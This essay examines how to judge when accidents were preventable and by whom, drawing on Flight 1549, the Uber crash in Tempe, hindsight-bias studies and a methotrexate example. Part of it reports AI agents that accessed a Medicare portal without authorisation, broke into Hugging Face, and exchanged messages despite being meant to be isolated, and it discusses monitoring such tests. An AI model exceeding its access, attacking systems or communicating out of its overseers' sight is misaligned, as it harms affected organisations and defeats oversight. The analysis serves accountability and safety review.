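Blame should therefore also depend on whether a person could still have stepped in after the agent's point of no return. If an agent went wrong at step 6, but a person was watching and could have stopped it at step 17, the company can't defend itself by showing that the agent never recovered after step 6. How late that person could have acted depends on the harm. In a coding task, they could step in at any time until the agent hands in its work or runs out of steps. If the harm is an email that should never go out, they have to step in before the agent sends it, because restarting the agent won't bring the email back.

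## Accident timelines and the time a supervisor needs

When an agent writes a wrong diagnosis at step 17, its supervisor needs time to stop it, and the agent keeps working in the meantime. She has to notice the sentence, understand that it is wrong, decide to step in and press a button, and then the software has to respond. When an accident leaves a recorded timeline, a reviewer can estimate how long each part of this takes and compare the total with the time available to prevent the harm.

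The first four delay the supervisor's order:

$$t_{\text{order}} = t_{\text{grounds}} + d_{\text{notice}} + d_{\text{understand}} + d_{\text{decide}} + d_{\text{act}}$$

Here $t_{\text{grounds}}$ is the moment her informed window opens, and each $d$ is a delay. The system responds after the order, and its response time helps determine the point of no return. If the tank took longer to shut down, its point of no return would come earlier. The tank's chances of rescue already include this delay, so subtracting it from the supervisor's time as well would count it twice.

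With high readings at steps 3, 4 and 5, the supervisor's informed window ran from step 5 to step 7. What she could achieve depends on her delay:

| Steps she needs | Earliest order | Best chance of saving the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 |

If noticing and deciding take one step, her usable window is steps 6 and 7, and her chance of averting the harm was at most 0.80. A reviewer who blames her for losing the full 0.95 expects her to react instantly. Delays also vary, and if she needs one step half the time and two steps the other half, her chance is 0.60.

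She can do some of this work early. At step 4 the probability of a fault was 13.9%, too low to justify a shutdown but high enough to plan for one. If she decided then to shut down after one more high reading, and deciding was the only slow part, she could give the order at step 5 and recover the 0.95.

The delays should be those of a competent supervisor who is watching the tank.

### Flight 1549

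On January 15, 2009, US Airways flight 1549 hit a flock of geese about two minutes after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed the plane on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board got out, five with serious injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2025) reconstructed the flight from its recorders and then tested in a simulator whether the plane could have reached a runway.

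The birds struck at about 15:27:11. Three seconds later, the captain said both engines were losing speed. He switched on the ignition within eight seconds of the strike and took over the controls within twelve. At 22 seconds he told the controller he was turning back towards LaGuardia. At 54 seconds the controller offered him runway 13, but he declined and said they might end up in the river. The plane touched the water about three and a half minutes after the strike.

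In the simulator, pilots made 20 attempts to reach an airport after turning immediately. Investigators discarded five because of poor data or malfunctions. Of the other 15, eight (53%) succeeded: two of six on LaGuardia's runway 22, five of seven on its runway 13, and one of two at Teterboro in New Jersey. In one further run, the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning back to runway 13 and didn't reach it.

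The 35 seconds stood for the time a real crew would need to recognise how much thrust they had lost and decide what to do. The simulator pilots didn't need that time because the investigators had fully briefed them on the manoeuvre. Their successes show that there was a physical window for reaching a runway when the birds struck, with about an even chance of success, but not that the real crew had time to use it.

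The failed run suggests that the crew had no time to spare, but it is a single run. Two of the seven immediate attempts on runway 13 also failed, so a failure would have been fairly likely even if the delay had made no difference. Shen and colleagues required 24 failures in a row before certifying that an AI agent had passed its point of no return. The flight result is believable mostly because a plane without thrust keeps losing height or speed while the crew decides.

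The answer also depends on which harm the reviewer means. The crew probably had no usable window to save the aircraft, but they had one to save the passengers, and they used it. Trying for a runway would have put the chance to save the passengers at risk, because seven of the 15 immediate attempts failed and a real failure could have brought the plane down in a city. According to ABC7 New York, Sullenberger told the board that he had to be sure of reaching LaGuardia before choosing it, because "I cannot afford to be wrong." Flight Safety Foundation reports that the board agreed, concluding that ditching in the river gave the best chance of a survivable accident.

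The crew's checklist also took up time. Airbus had designed it for a double engine failure above 20,000 feet, where a crew has many minutes, but the birds struck below 3,000. It called for 300 knots to restart the engines, and the plane never exceeded 214 after the strike. If the engines hadn't restarted after 30 seconds, the crew had to switch them off and wait another 30 before switching them on again. The first officer found the right page quickly because he had just finished his training, but the crew never got to the later parts, including the steps for ditching. With a shorter checklist, the pilots might still not have restarted the engines, but they would have had more time to prepare to land on the river.

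The landing also damaged the rear of the fuselage, making the rear slide-rafts unusable, and this harm could have been averted even earlier. The NTSB partly attributed it to the Federal Aviation Administration, which had approved the plane for ditching without checking whether pilots could achieve the required descent without engine thrust. The standard assumed that the plane would meet the water at an angle of about half a degree. In 11 of 12 simulated ditchings it came down at between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees, and the real flight came down at 3.4. In the other simulation, an Airbus test pilot did better using a special technique. An ordinary captain therefore had little chance of preventing the damage, but the regulator could have discovered the problem years before.

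### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, in Tempe, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 44 mph. The person supervising it had time to act but was looking elsewhere. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a log of what the car's software did, with several entries per second.

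The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next three seconds, the classification switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other", then changed to "bicycle". With each change, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as stationary or as moving along the next lane, although she was walking steadily towards the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

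The software detected the pedestrian partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact and planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software classified the situation as an emergency. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms and to give the human operator time to take over. But it did not alert the operator when that second began. After the delay, it was to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. It calculated that braking would not, so with 0.2 seconds left it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

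The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked afterwards.

#### When stopping became impossible

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect Herzberg and begin to respond. The two-second estimate counts from 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car came out of a bend, because drivers in a bend don't usually scan beyond their own lane. The four-second estimate counts from when the radar first detected her.

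These estimates seem too cautious. At the braking rate police measured on that road, the car would have taken 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph, and the investigators appear to have counted back 2.1 seconds from the impact. But a car braking to a stop covers only about half the distance it would have covered at its original speed in the same time. This car needed about 70 feet to stop, a distance it would have covered in about 1.1 seconds without braking, so the last chance to brake to a full stop was about 1.1 seconds before impact. An attentive operator would have had about 2.8 seconds after the bend, or 4.5 after the first detection, to start braking.

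If moving her foot to the brake took 1.5 seconds, James Green's upper estimate for the bodily reaction, Vasquez had to recognise the danger at least 2.6 seconds before impact. That left her 1.3 seconds after the bend to see Herzberg and understand that she was crossing. This is a short time, but the road was lit, nothing blocked the view, and watching the road was the operator's job. Vasquez looked up too late to brake in time.

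The software had to start braking earlier than the car's brakes required. It could brake at no more than 0.71 g, compared with the 0.92 g the police measured, and had to build up to that force gradually. With both limits, the car needed about 134 feet to stop, so the software had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. It identified the emergency almost a second too late for that.

With 1.2 seconds to go, the car still had about 73 feet left and would have needed about 68 to stop under full braking. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car might not have stopped in time, but it would at least have hit her much more slowly. By this estimate, the one-second suppression of braking began just before the last moment when the car could have stopped in time and ended well after it.

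#### Each party's window

Putting everyone on one timeline shows how different their opportunities were. All times are in seconds before impact unless the table gives another unit:

| Party and what they could have done | Window opens | Window closes |
|---|---|---|
| Uber: keep Volvo's emergency braking on, or keep a second operator in the car | Months before | Start of the trip |
| Uber: monitor the operator's gaze live | Start of the trip | A few seconds before |
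| Herzberg: stop before reaching the car's lane | At least 5.6 | About 1.5 |
| Software: brake within its own limits | 5.6 at the earliest | About 2.1 |
| Attentive operator: brake | 3.9 to 5.6 | About 1.1 |
| Vasquez, after she looked up: brake | About 1.0 | Already closed |

The car's sensors had enough information to justify braking, as Uber showed when it later simulated the crash with software from September 2018. In the simulation, that version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The version in the car had the same kind of evidence but discarded it each time it reclassified her. The people who designed that software are responsible for this, just as an AI agent's designers are responsible when its memory loses a warning.

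Uber had much more time to prevent the crash than anybody on the road. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic braking, which Uber's system switched off because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk and found that its system would have warned the operator 2.5 seconds before impact and begun braking at 1.4 seconds. Even if the operator did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 of the variations, since slowing down gave her time to get clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to solve the braking conflict. This needed some months, but it shows that Uber had an alternative to switching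 the system off.

About five months before the crash, Uber also went from two operators per car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The second operator had recorded unusual events on a laptop and might have missed Herzberg too, but from the next seat would almost certainly have noticed that the driver kept looking at her phone.

Uber's blame depends on whether it had grounds to act within those windows. Its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. The NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation, and worse when it rarely fails. The cars had cameras pointing at the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and the investigators found no sign that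 anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. On the night of the crash, she spent 34% of her driving time looking down. On the first lap of the route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the stretch of road where she later hit Herzberg. After the crash, Uber installed a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for a few seconds.

Herzberg could have seen the headlights from at least 350 feet away. A high level of methamphetamine in her blood had probably impaired her perception and judgement, so her informed window is harder to determine than it appears in the table.

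#### Who paid for it

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight, Herzberg's crossing, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. The NTSB doesn't assign blame, and American law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages.

Prosecutors charged only Vasquez and declined to charge Uber as a company. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* reports that Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023).

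Her lawyers said that she had been looking at a work messaging program on one phone while a television show played on another. The investigators thought she had been watching the show. Her window is the same in either case, because she wasn't watching the road, but the difference matters for blame. If Uber expected operators to read messages while driving, it helped distract her. Her lawyer also argued that with only one person in the car, a crash was bound to happen eventually. The prosecutor replied that her only job was to keep her eyes on the road.

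A piece in the *Arizona State Law Journal* raises the question of whether it is reasonable to expect anybody to respond instantly. It isn't. If Vasquez's job had been to wait for the alert, the 0.2 seconds it gave her would make her case a clear example of a moral crumple zone. But her job was to watch the road, which would have given her several seconds to respond, and she lacked that time because she had chosen to look away.

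The operator can be to blame without being the only one. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, use the Tempe crash as one of two worked examples of a method for mapping responsibility. They warn that an operator can become a "liability sink", which is much the same as a moral crumple zone. They want developers to write down, before any accident, who is responsible for which decisions, actions and omissions. An entry such as "this manager is responsible for checking that operators watch the road" would have made it clear who at Uber was responsible for acting during the company's long window to prevent the crash.

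### Preventing an incident and limiting the damage

Uber's software drove along a mapped route with a person in the car. AI agents that work over the internet can affect systems whose owners don't know the agents are there, and their developers may learn what happened only after it is over. People could still prevent further damage then by containing the agents and telling those affected. The window for preventing this second harm may open only after the window for preventing the first has closed.

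On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least six weeks after it could last have prevented the access, and told the government on September 10. The government could still have begun its own checks as soon as it heard, but that was 84 days after the event.

OpenAI may have failed in two ways during those 84 days. For at least 44 of them, it didn't know about the access. To blame it for that period, a reviewer would have to show that it should have been checking its agents' activity and that a reasonable check would have revealed the access. Then, for 10 to 40 days, depending on when in August it found out, OpenAI knew and the government did not. It needed some of this time to confirm what had happened, and only the rest counts as delay. How much harm the delay did depends on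 whether the government could still have protected anything.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's August technical report and press coverage, the attack ran from July 11 to July 13, Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and on July 20 OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them. The window for preventing the break-in had closed by July 13 at the latest, so containing the agents a week later could only prevent further attacks.

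Hugging Face could see the intrusion but, at least at first, not where the agents came from. OpenAI had the agents' records, and from July 16 at the latest it had a public reason to search them. Whether it had reason to search earlier depends on what its staff could see during the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

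If the agents exchanged all this over the three days of the attack, they averaged about 16 items a minute. No supervisor could read and understand messages that fast, so a person watching them would have had almost no usable window, even if the evidence was visible. An automatic monitor that stopped the test at the first sign of unauthorised communication might have had a usable window. As with the tank's inspections, the reviewer should then look at whoever decided how the test would be monitored.

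The two incidents may also be connected. If OpenAI had discovered the Medicare access within a few days, it would have had about three weeks before July 11 to check whether its agents were staying within their limits. Detecting one incident late can therefore mean missing a chance to prevent the next, though in this case only if an earlier discovery would have led OpenAI to change how it ran that test.

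### What supervisors feel responsible for

One way to give a supervisor more usable time is to make her decision easier. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Don't blame me*, with 274 people recruited online to supervise a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten short videos in which the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather. Ten seconds later, the screen showed six possible actions, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

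A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe. Depending on the group, it left participants with six, four, two or one to choose from. In the first nine rounds, the correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant would experience at least one.

People with only one permitted action decided faster and crashed less often than people with two, four or six. They also felt less responsible for the crash, less able to have prevented it and less knowledgeable about it. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt, how accurate they were or how fast they decided.

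In the last round nobody had a physical window, however many buttons they could press. If people's sense of responsibility followed the facts about that crash, all four groups should have felt equally free of responsibility. Their sense of responsibility seems to have followed the appearance of choice instead. But the questionnaire asked about "the crash of the drone", and people with several options had also made more wrong choices in the first nine rounds. Some of them may instead have felt responsible because they had crashed drones they could have saved.

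The results for other parties are less clear. Participants' views of the developer's responsibility didn't differ significantly between groups. The paper's summary also reports no difference in their views of the AI system's responsibility, but its results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions. The participants weren't trained drone supervisors, and nothing real was at stake.

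Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options as long as a meaningful choice remains, and warn against adding fake choices to keep people feeling responsible. Judging by the last round, a company that gave its supervisors two useless buttons might find that they readily accept blame for accidents they could not have prevented. A supervisor with one working button does have a window for preventing the harm, even if she feels that the decision isn't really hers. A reviewer who asks a supervisor after an accident whether she could have prevented it should therefore check her answer against the timeline.

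## How reviewers judge preventability after an incident

A reviewer who checks a supervisor's account against the timeline knows how the incident ended, which the supervisor didn't know at the time. This makes the warnings look clearer than they were, so the reviewer may conclude that the supervisor had grounds to act before she actually had them.

### Hindsight

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, tested how knowing an outcome changes people's judgement of how likely it was. Students in Israel read a description of about 150 words of an unfamiliar event, such as the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. The other four groups each read an added final sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one, so three of them received false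 information.

Students who were not told the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%. Those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%, though they were supposed to judge from the same description. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in every one the outcome seemed more likely to people who were told it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The reported outcome also affected which facts the students thought mattered. Those told of a British victory gave more weight to the fact that British officers had learned caution after sharp reverses than those told of a Gurkha victory did.

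In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students the outcome but asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. The average increase was still 9.2 points. In the third, 94 students had to guess how other students, who didn't know the outcome, had answered, which is close to a reviewer's job. Those who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome is therefore unlikely to be enough.

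Fischhoff calculated that telling people an outcome had occurred roughly doubled the odds they gave it. Suppose a reviewer who knows the tank's valve stuck doubles the odds of a fault in the same way. At step 4, the supervisor's readings justified a 13.9% probability of a fault, which was too low to justify a shutdown. Doubling the odds raises that probability to 24%, and a shutdown then seems to prevent an expected loss of 1.16, more than its cost of 1. The reviewer would conclude that the informed window opened at step 4, when it opened at step 5.

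This is only an illustration, because Fischhoff asked how likely an outcome was, not whether anyone could have avoided it. Hindsight could also distort judgments of the physical window in the opposite direction. Fischhoff called the effect "creeping determinism" because reported outcomes come to seem inevitable. A reviewer who thinks the rupture was bound to happen may overlook a late chance to prevent it.

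FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 work. One, with 890 participants, reproduced the second experiment and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Two later attempts, from 2024 and 2025, failed. Researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings, so these failures don't disprove it. But they are a reason not to treat the doubled odds as a constant that a reviewer could correct for.

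Knowing the outcome also affects how experts judge conduct. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to rate the care in 21 cases that had ended badly. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The anaesthetists, who didn't know the study's purpose, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

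The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was changed to a temporary one. The worse outcome led to significantly harsher ratings in 15 of the 21 pairs.

A severe injury can be a sign that something went wrong that the notes don't mention, so a reviewer might defend some of this difference. That possibility is a reason to look for the missing facts, but it doesn't make the recorded care any worse. The anaesthetists were also judging whether the care met a standard, which has more to do with fault than with when the injury became unavoidable.

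The effect isn't always this strong. When researchers surveyed several hundred doctors about malpractice cases, changing the patient's outcome barely affected how many said the patient should have seen a specialist, but changing the symptoms affected it a lot. It may help to ask reviewers what should have been done next rather than whether the care was good enough.

### How far reviewers agree

Reviewers also disagree with one another, as Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer showed in a 2001 study of 111 deaths at seven American veterans' hospitals. According to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*, the reviewing doctors thought optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, and called 6% probably or definitely preventable. But in nearly every case where one doctor blamed an error for a death, most of the other reviewers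 disagreed.

In *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (2016), Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues reanalysed the same 111 deaths and added 191 deaths of British patients over 65 who had respiratory complaints. Most cases were reviewed by several doctors. Each reviewer rated the death in one of five categories, from "definitely preventable" to "definitely not", and estimated the chance that the patient could have been saved.

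The reliability of a single review was 0.27 in Britain and 0.23 in the United States, so about a quarter of the variation in ratings came from differences between the deaths. The rest came from differences between reviewers and from inconsistency.

With ratings this unreliable, a high score from one reviewer is probably too high. The average British estimate was 17.5%. If a reviewer puts a death at 70%, a rough correction keeps only 27% of the distance from the average:

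$$17.5 + 0.27 \times (70 - 17.5) \approx 32$$

The best guess is that an average reviewer would put the chance of saving this patient at about 32%. In both countries, reviewers rated the death probably or definitely preventable in about 9% of individual reviews. When Manaseki-Holland and colleagues used a more careful model to adjust for inconsistency, less than 1% of deaths remained in those categories.

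Better care could still have saved more than 1% of the patients. If we take the average British estimate of 17.5% literally, it would have saved about 33 of the 191, even though hardly any of them had an even chance of being saved. The count of "preventable deaths" depends on the cut-off, just as the tank's closing time did. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues doubt that the estimates are good enough for this calculation, and recommend using them only to rank the quality of care.

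A critic in the APSF newsletter (2001) pointed out that Hayward and Hofer's unadjusted 6% was very close to the 8% in an earlier American study. In a later English study, *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015) found that 3.6% of 3,400 deaths were avoidable. But reviewers can agree on how many deaths were preventable and still disagree about which ones, and blame depends on the individual case. When two of Hogan and colleagues' reviewers read the same record, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, despite training, a standard form and expert advice.

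Reviewers find it easier to agree on whether harm happened than on whether it was preventable. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, a committee examined the records of the same deceased patients twice. Its judgments had good reliability on whether care had harmed a patient but only fair reliability on whether that harm was preventable. In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, the reliability of a single reviewer's preventability rating was only 0.14.

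Adding reviewers helps. If one reviewer has reliability $r$, the average of $n$ independent reviewers has

$$\frac{nr}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

If a single reviewer's ratings have a reliability of $r = 0.27$, averaging five reviewers' ratings raises reliability to 0.65, and reaching 0.8 takes eleven reviewers. Few organisations will pay for eleven, and averaging doesn't remove a bias they all share, such as hindsight.

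### Changing the wrong thing after a failure

People who learn how a task ended may still misjudge which of their own decisions mattered. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 26 people play six rounds of a naval game. Each player commanded five aircraft for up to seven minutes. Every minute, one AI adviser recommended how many to use for defence and another how many to use for attack. The player made the final decision.

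Scores depended mostly on when players launched their defenders, and players did best when they launched them late and a few at a time. The timing of attacks mattered less. Yet after a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even when they kept the same defensive strategy. After a good game, they were more likely to keep their attack timing the same.

Parakh and Feigh conclude that the players blamed the wrong decisions. They inferred this from how people played, but some players may have held back their attack for another reason, such as keeping aircraft in reserve. Still, an organisation can make the same mistake after an accident if it makes the easiest change without testing whether it would have prevented the harm.

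Judgements may also depend on the role each party played. In recent experiments on harms caused by a human and an AI acting one after the other, participants considered the AI more of a cause when it had chosen how to reach the goal, and the human more of a cause when the human had chosen both the goal and the means. When the two swapped roles, participants judged the human more causal even for the same action. They also considered the developer highly causal, even though the developer was far from the harm. The experiments measured judgements of causation, but a window of preventability depends on who could still have stopped the harm. A reviewer who starts by asking who caused it may never examine some of the people who had a chance to intervene.

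### A review procedure

A reviewer can guard against some of these errors by working in a fixed order and writing down each answer before starting the next step.

| Step | Records needed |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the harm | Damage or injury reports, with times |
| 2. Reconstruct the state at each moment | Sensor data, saved files, software versions and settings |
| 3. Reconstruct what each party could see | Screens, messages and delivery times, AI inputs and outputs, rosters, written duties |
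| 4. Find both ends of each window | Simulations, replays or expert estimates; the costs of acting |
| 5. Subtract reaction time | Response times from ordinary work or from tests |
| 6. Look for earlier choices | Design and staffing decisions, inspection schedules, reports of similar events |

Suppose an AI tool in a clinic drafts repeat prescriptions. This example extends a case in *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a way to review failures of clinical AI. A patient takes methotrexate, an arthritis drug normally taken once a week that can be fatal if taken daily. On Monday at 10 a.m., the tool copies a mistaken daily dose from an old pill bottle, and the doctor signs the prescription. The patient starts taking the daily dose on Tuesday. On Friday at 4 p.m., she messages the clinic about mouth sores. The clinic closes at 5 p.m., nobody reads the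 message over the weekend, and by the following Monday she is in hospital with severe poisoning.

The reviewer first has to decide which harm to examine. The window for preventing the wrong prescription closed when the doctor signed it, but people had several more days to prevent the poisoning. Here we examine the poisoning and look for times when someone had at least an even chance of averting it.

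To reconstruct the state, the reviewer needs to know when the patient took each tablet, what her blood tests showed and which version of the tool the clinic was using. Mui and colleagues recommend saving the tool's input, output, version, screen layout and any logs as soon as someone reports a problem. If the clinic can't provide these records, Mui and colleagues would record this as a limitation and, where relevant, as a weakness in how the clinic manages the tool.

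For the third step, the reviewer needs the doctor's screen as it looked at 10 a.m. on Monday. A second doctor, who doesn't know what happened to the patient, can then say what a careful doctor should have done with that information. The second doctor can still guess that a case sent for review ended badly, but mixing it with prescriptions that caused no trouble makes guessing harder. The second doctor should also read the record forwards, stopping at each decision. Fischhoff suggests that reasoning back from an outcome can hide the ways things might have gone differently, much as solving a maze from the exit can hide its wrong turns.

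Reviewers do have to work backwards to find when the physical window closed. Suppose a specialist estimates that stopping the tablets by Friday night would have had a 0.8 probability of preventing severe poisoning, falling to 0.6 by Saturday night and 0.1 by Sunday night. The window for an even chance then closed on Saturday night. The third step establishes when each informed window opened. The doctor's opened at 10 a.m. on Monday if the screen showed the word "daily", because a doctor should know that daily dosing is dangerous. The nurse who handles messages had no grounds to act until 4 p.m. on Friday.

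If a competent nurse normally takes two hours to reach a new message, the nurse wouldn't have read this warning before the clinic closed at 5 p.m., and by the time she came back on Monday, it was too late. She therefore had no usable window, even though the log seems to show that she ignored the warning for almost three days. The doctor did have a usable window, because he needed only a moment to read the dose and had plenty of time to correct it.

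The last step is to look for choices that created the danger or shortened the time available. A manager decided that nobody would read messages at weekends, and someone installed the tool without an automatic check for daily methotrexate. Both had their own window for preventing the harm, and the reviewer has to go through the same steps for each. For example, if a patient complained about an unread weekend message a month before the incident, the manager had grounds to change the arrangement.

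Several reviewers should judge whether the harm was preventable, working separately at first. The report should give the range of their answers, because "three of five reviewers thought the doctor should have noticed" is more honest than "the doctor should have noticed". It should also distinguish answers based on measurements from those based on opinion.

### Signed logs and orders nobody gave

Companies that expect to be blamed may have a reason to alter their records. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a system to guard against this in groups of AI agents, robots and human supervisors. Every message carries its author's digital signature, lists the earlier messages it responds to and states its intended effect. At regular intervals, the system calculates a short code from the recent messages and links it to the previous code. The manufacturer, operator, insurer and regulator all hold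 the same codes, so if anyone later changes or deletes a message, the others can detect it.

An ordinary log also has no entry for an order nobody gave. Audita therefore keeps a register of duties, such as "stop the machine before a worker enters". When someone fails to give a required order, Audita treats the omission as a possible cause, just as it would a sent message. It discards commands whose effects never reached the harm. It then tests whether changing the remaining messages or omissions would have averted the harm, and replays the run to confirm the answer.

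It grades each party with a version of Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|X| + |W|}$$

where $X$ is a smallest set of messages or omissions that must change to avert the harm, and $W$ is whatever the test has to hold fixed. If two commands would each have been enough to cause an injury, both have to change, and each sender gets 1/2.

Du and Chen tested Audita on 74 simulated incidents in which a machine hit a maintenance worker because nobody had ordered it to stop. Audita correctly blamed the missing order every time. Language models acting as judges blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs, unless the list of suspects included the party that had stayed silent. In another 300 simulated accidents where nobody was at fault, the judges always named someone, even though the instructions allowed them to answer "NONE". Du and Chen mainly used Qwen2.5-72B,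 an older model, so current models may do better.

Audita's perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because Du and Chen designed the incidents and worked out the right answers using Audita's own definition of causation. The verdicts also depend heavily on the register of duties. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of conduct, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. A company that writes its own register could leave out its managers' duties.

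The grade also doesn't show when the missing order was due, so a reviewer still has to work out the supervisor's window. Audita does have separate findings for breaking a duty and causing a harm, so it can record that a supervisor ignored a warning when it was already too late to help. But its log covers only messages sent through the system. It can show that a warning reached the supervisor's screen, but not whether she was looking at it, which was the central question about the operator in the Tempe crash.

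Du and Chen also prove that no standard based only on the agents' recorded messages and inputs can both clear every agent that followed the rules and catch every agent whose wrong answer caused harm. This is because an agent can follow every duty and still make an honest mistake that causes harm.

### Blame and learning

One objection to such reviews is that they look for blame at all. People who expect punishment may hide mistakes, report fewer near misses and tell investigators as little as possible. The next review then has worse records, and the organisation is slower to find faults it could have fixed. Fischhoff thought it "both unfair and self-defeating" to condemn people for errors in fallible systems without improving those systems.

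Mui and colleagues propose a "blame-free but not accountability-free" review of AI failures in patient care, modelled on the morbidity and mortality conferences at which surgeons discuss cases that went wrong. A group of clinicians and other specialists identifies what triggered the failure, how the AI or the way people used it created a risk, how this affected the patient's care and what should change. Each review ends with a corrective action, a deadline and the name of someone responsible for carrying it out.

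In a trial of the classification on five short cases, two raters agreed on all 20 classifications. This is weak evidence because there were few cases and the raters' initials match those of two of the paper's authors. The paper didn't test whether blame-free reviews lead people to report more or prevent harm.

A second objection is that a review confined to the window misses whatever made the window so short. In the methotrexate case, a reviewer who looked only at the nurse would correctly find that she had no time to act, and might then close the file, leaving the weekend arrangement in place for the next patient. A commentary published with the reprint of Fischhoff's paper describes a similar disagreement among safety specialists. Some try to reconstruct the causes of past errors and remove them one by one, while others study the conditions that shape people's work, partly because hindsight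 makes past causes look more certain than they are.

The answer to both objections is that an inquiry can look beyond the window even if blame is confined to it. To blame the manager for the weekend arrangement, a reviewer must show that the manager had reason to change it and could have done so in time. To recommend changing it, the reviewer doesn't need to find anyone at fault, only to show that weekend cover would give nurses more time in future cases and would be worth the cost.

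This reply answers the second objection well because it lets the inquiry go back as far as is useful without blaming more people. The inquiry still has to stop somewhere, but reviewers can decide where by weighing the cost and likely benefit of each change. The reply only partly answers the first objection. A nurse may not care that the two reviews have different purposes if her employer can use her statement from the first in the second. Keeping statements confidential would help, but the clinic would then need other evidence, such as logs, to decide on blame. Even a legal barrier may not reassure her, since the rule that keeps American accident reports out of civil suits for damages did not stop prosecutors from charging the operator in Tempe.

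Dropping blame altogether also has a disadvantage. The nurse and the doctor are the easiest people to identify, but a manager or a software company may have had months to prevent the same harm. If reviewers never ask who had grounds to act, the manager or company could be left with a list of improvements and no reason to hurry. Someone might then blame the nurse anyway, without working out that she had no time to act.
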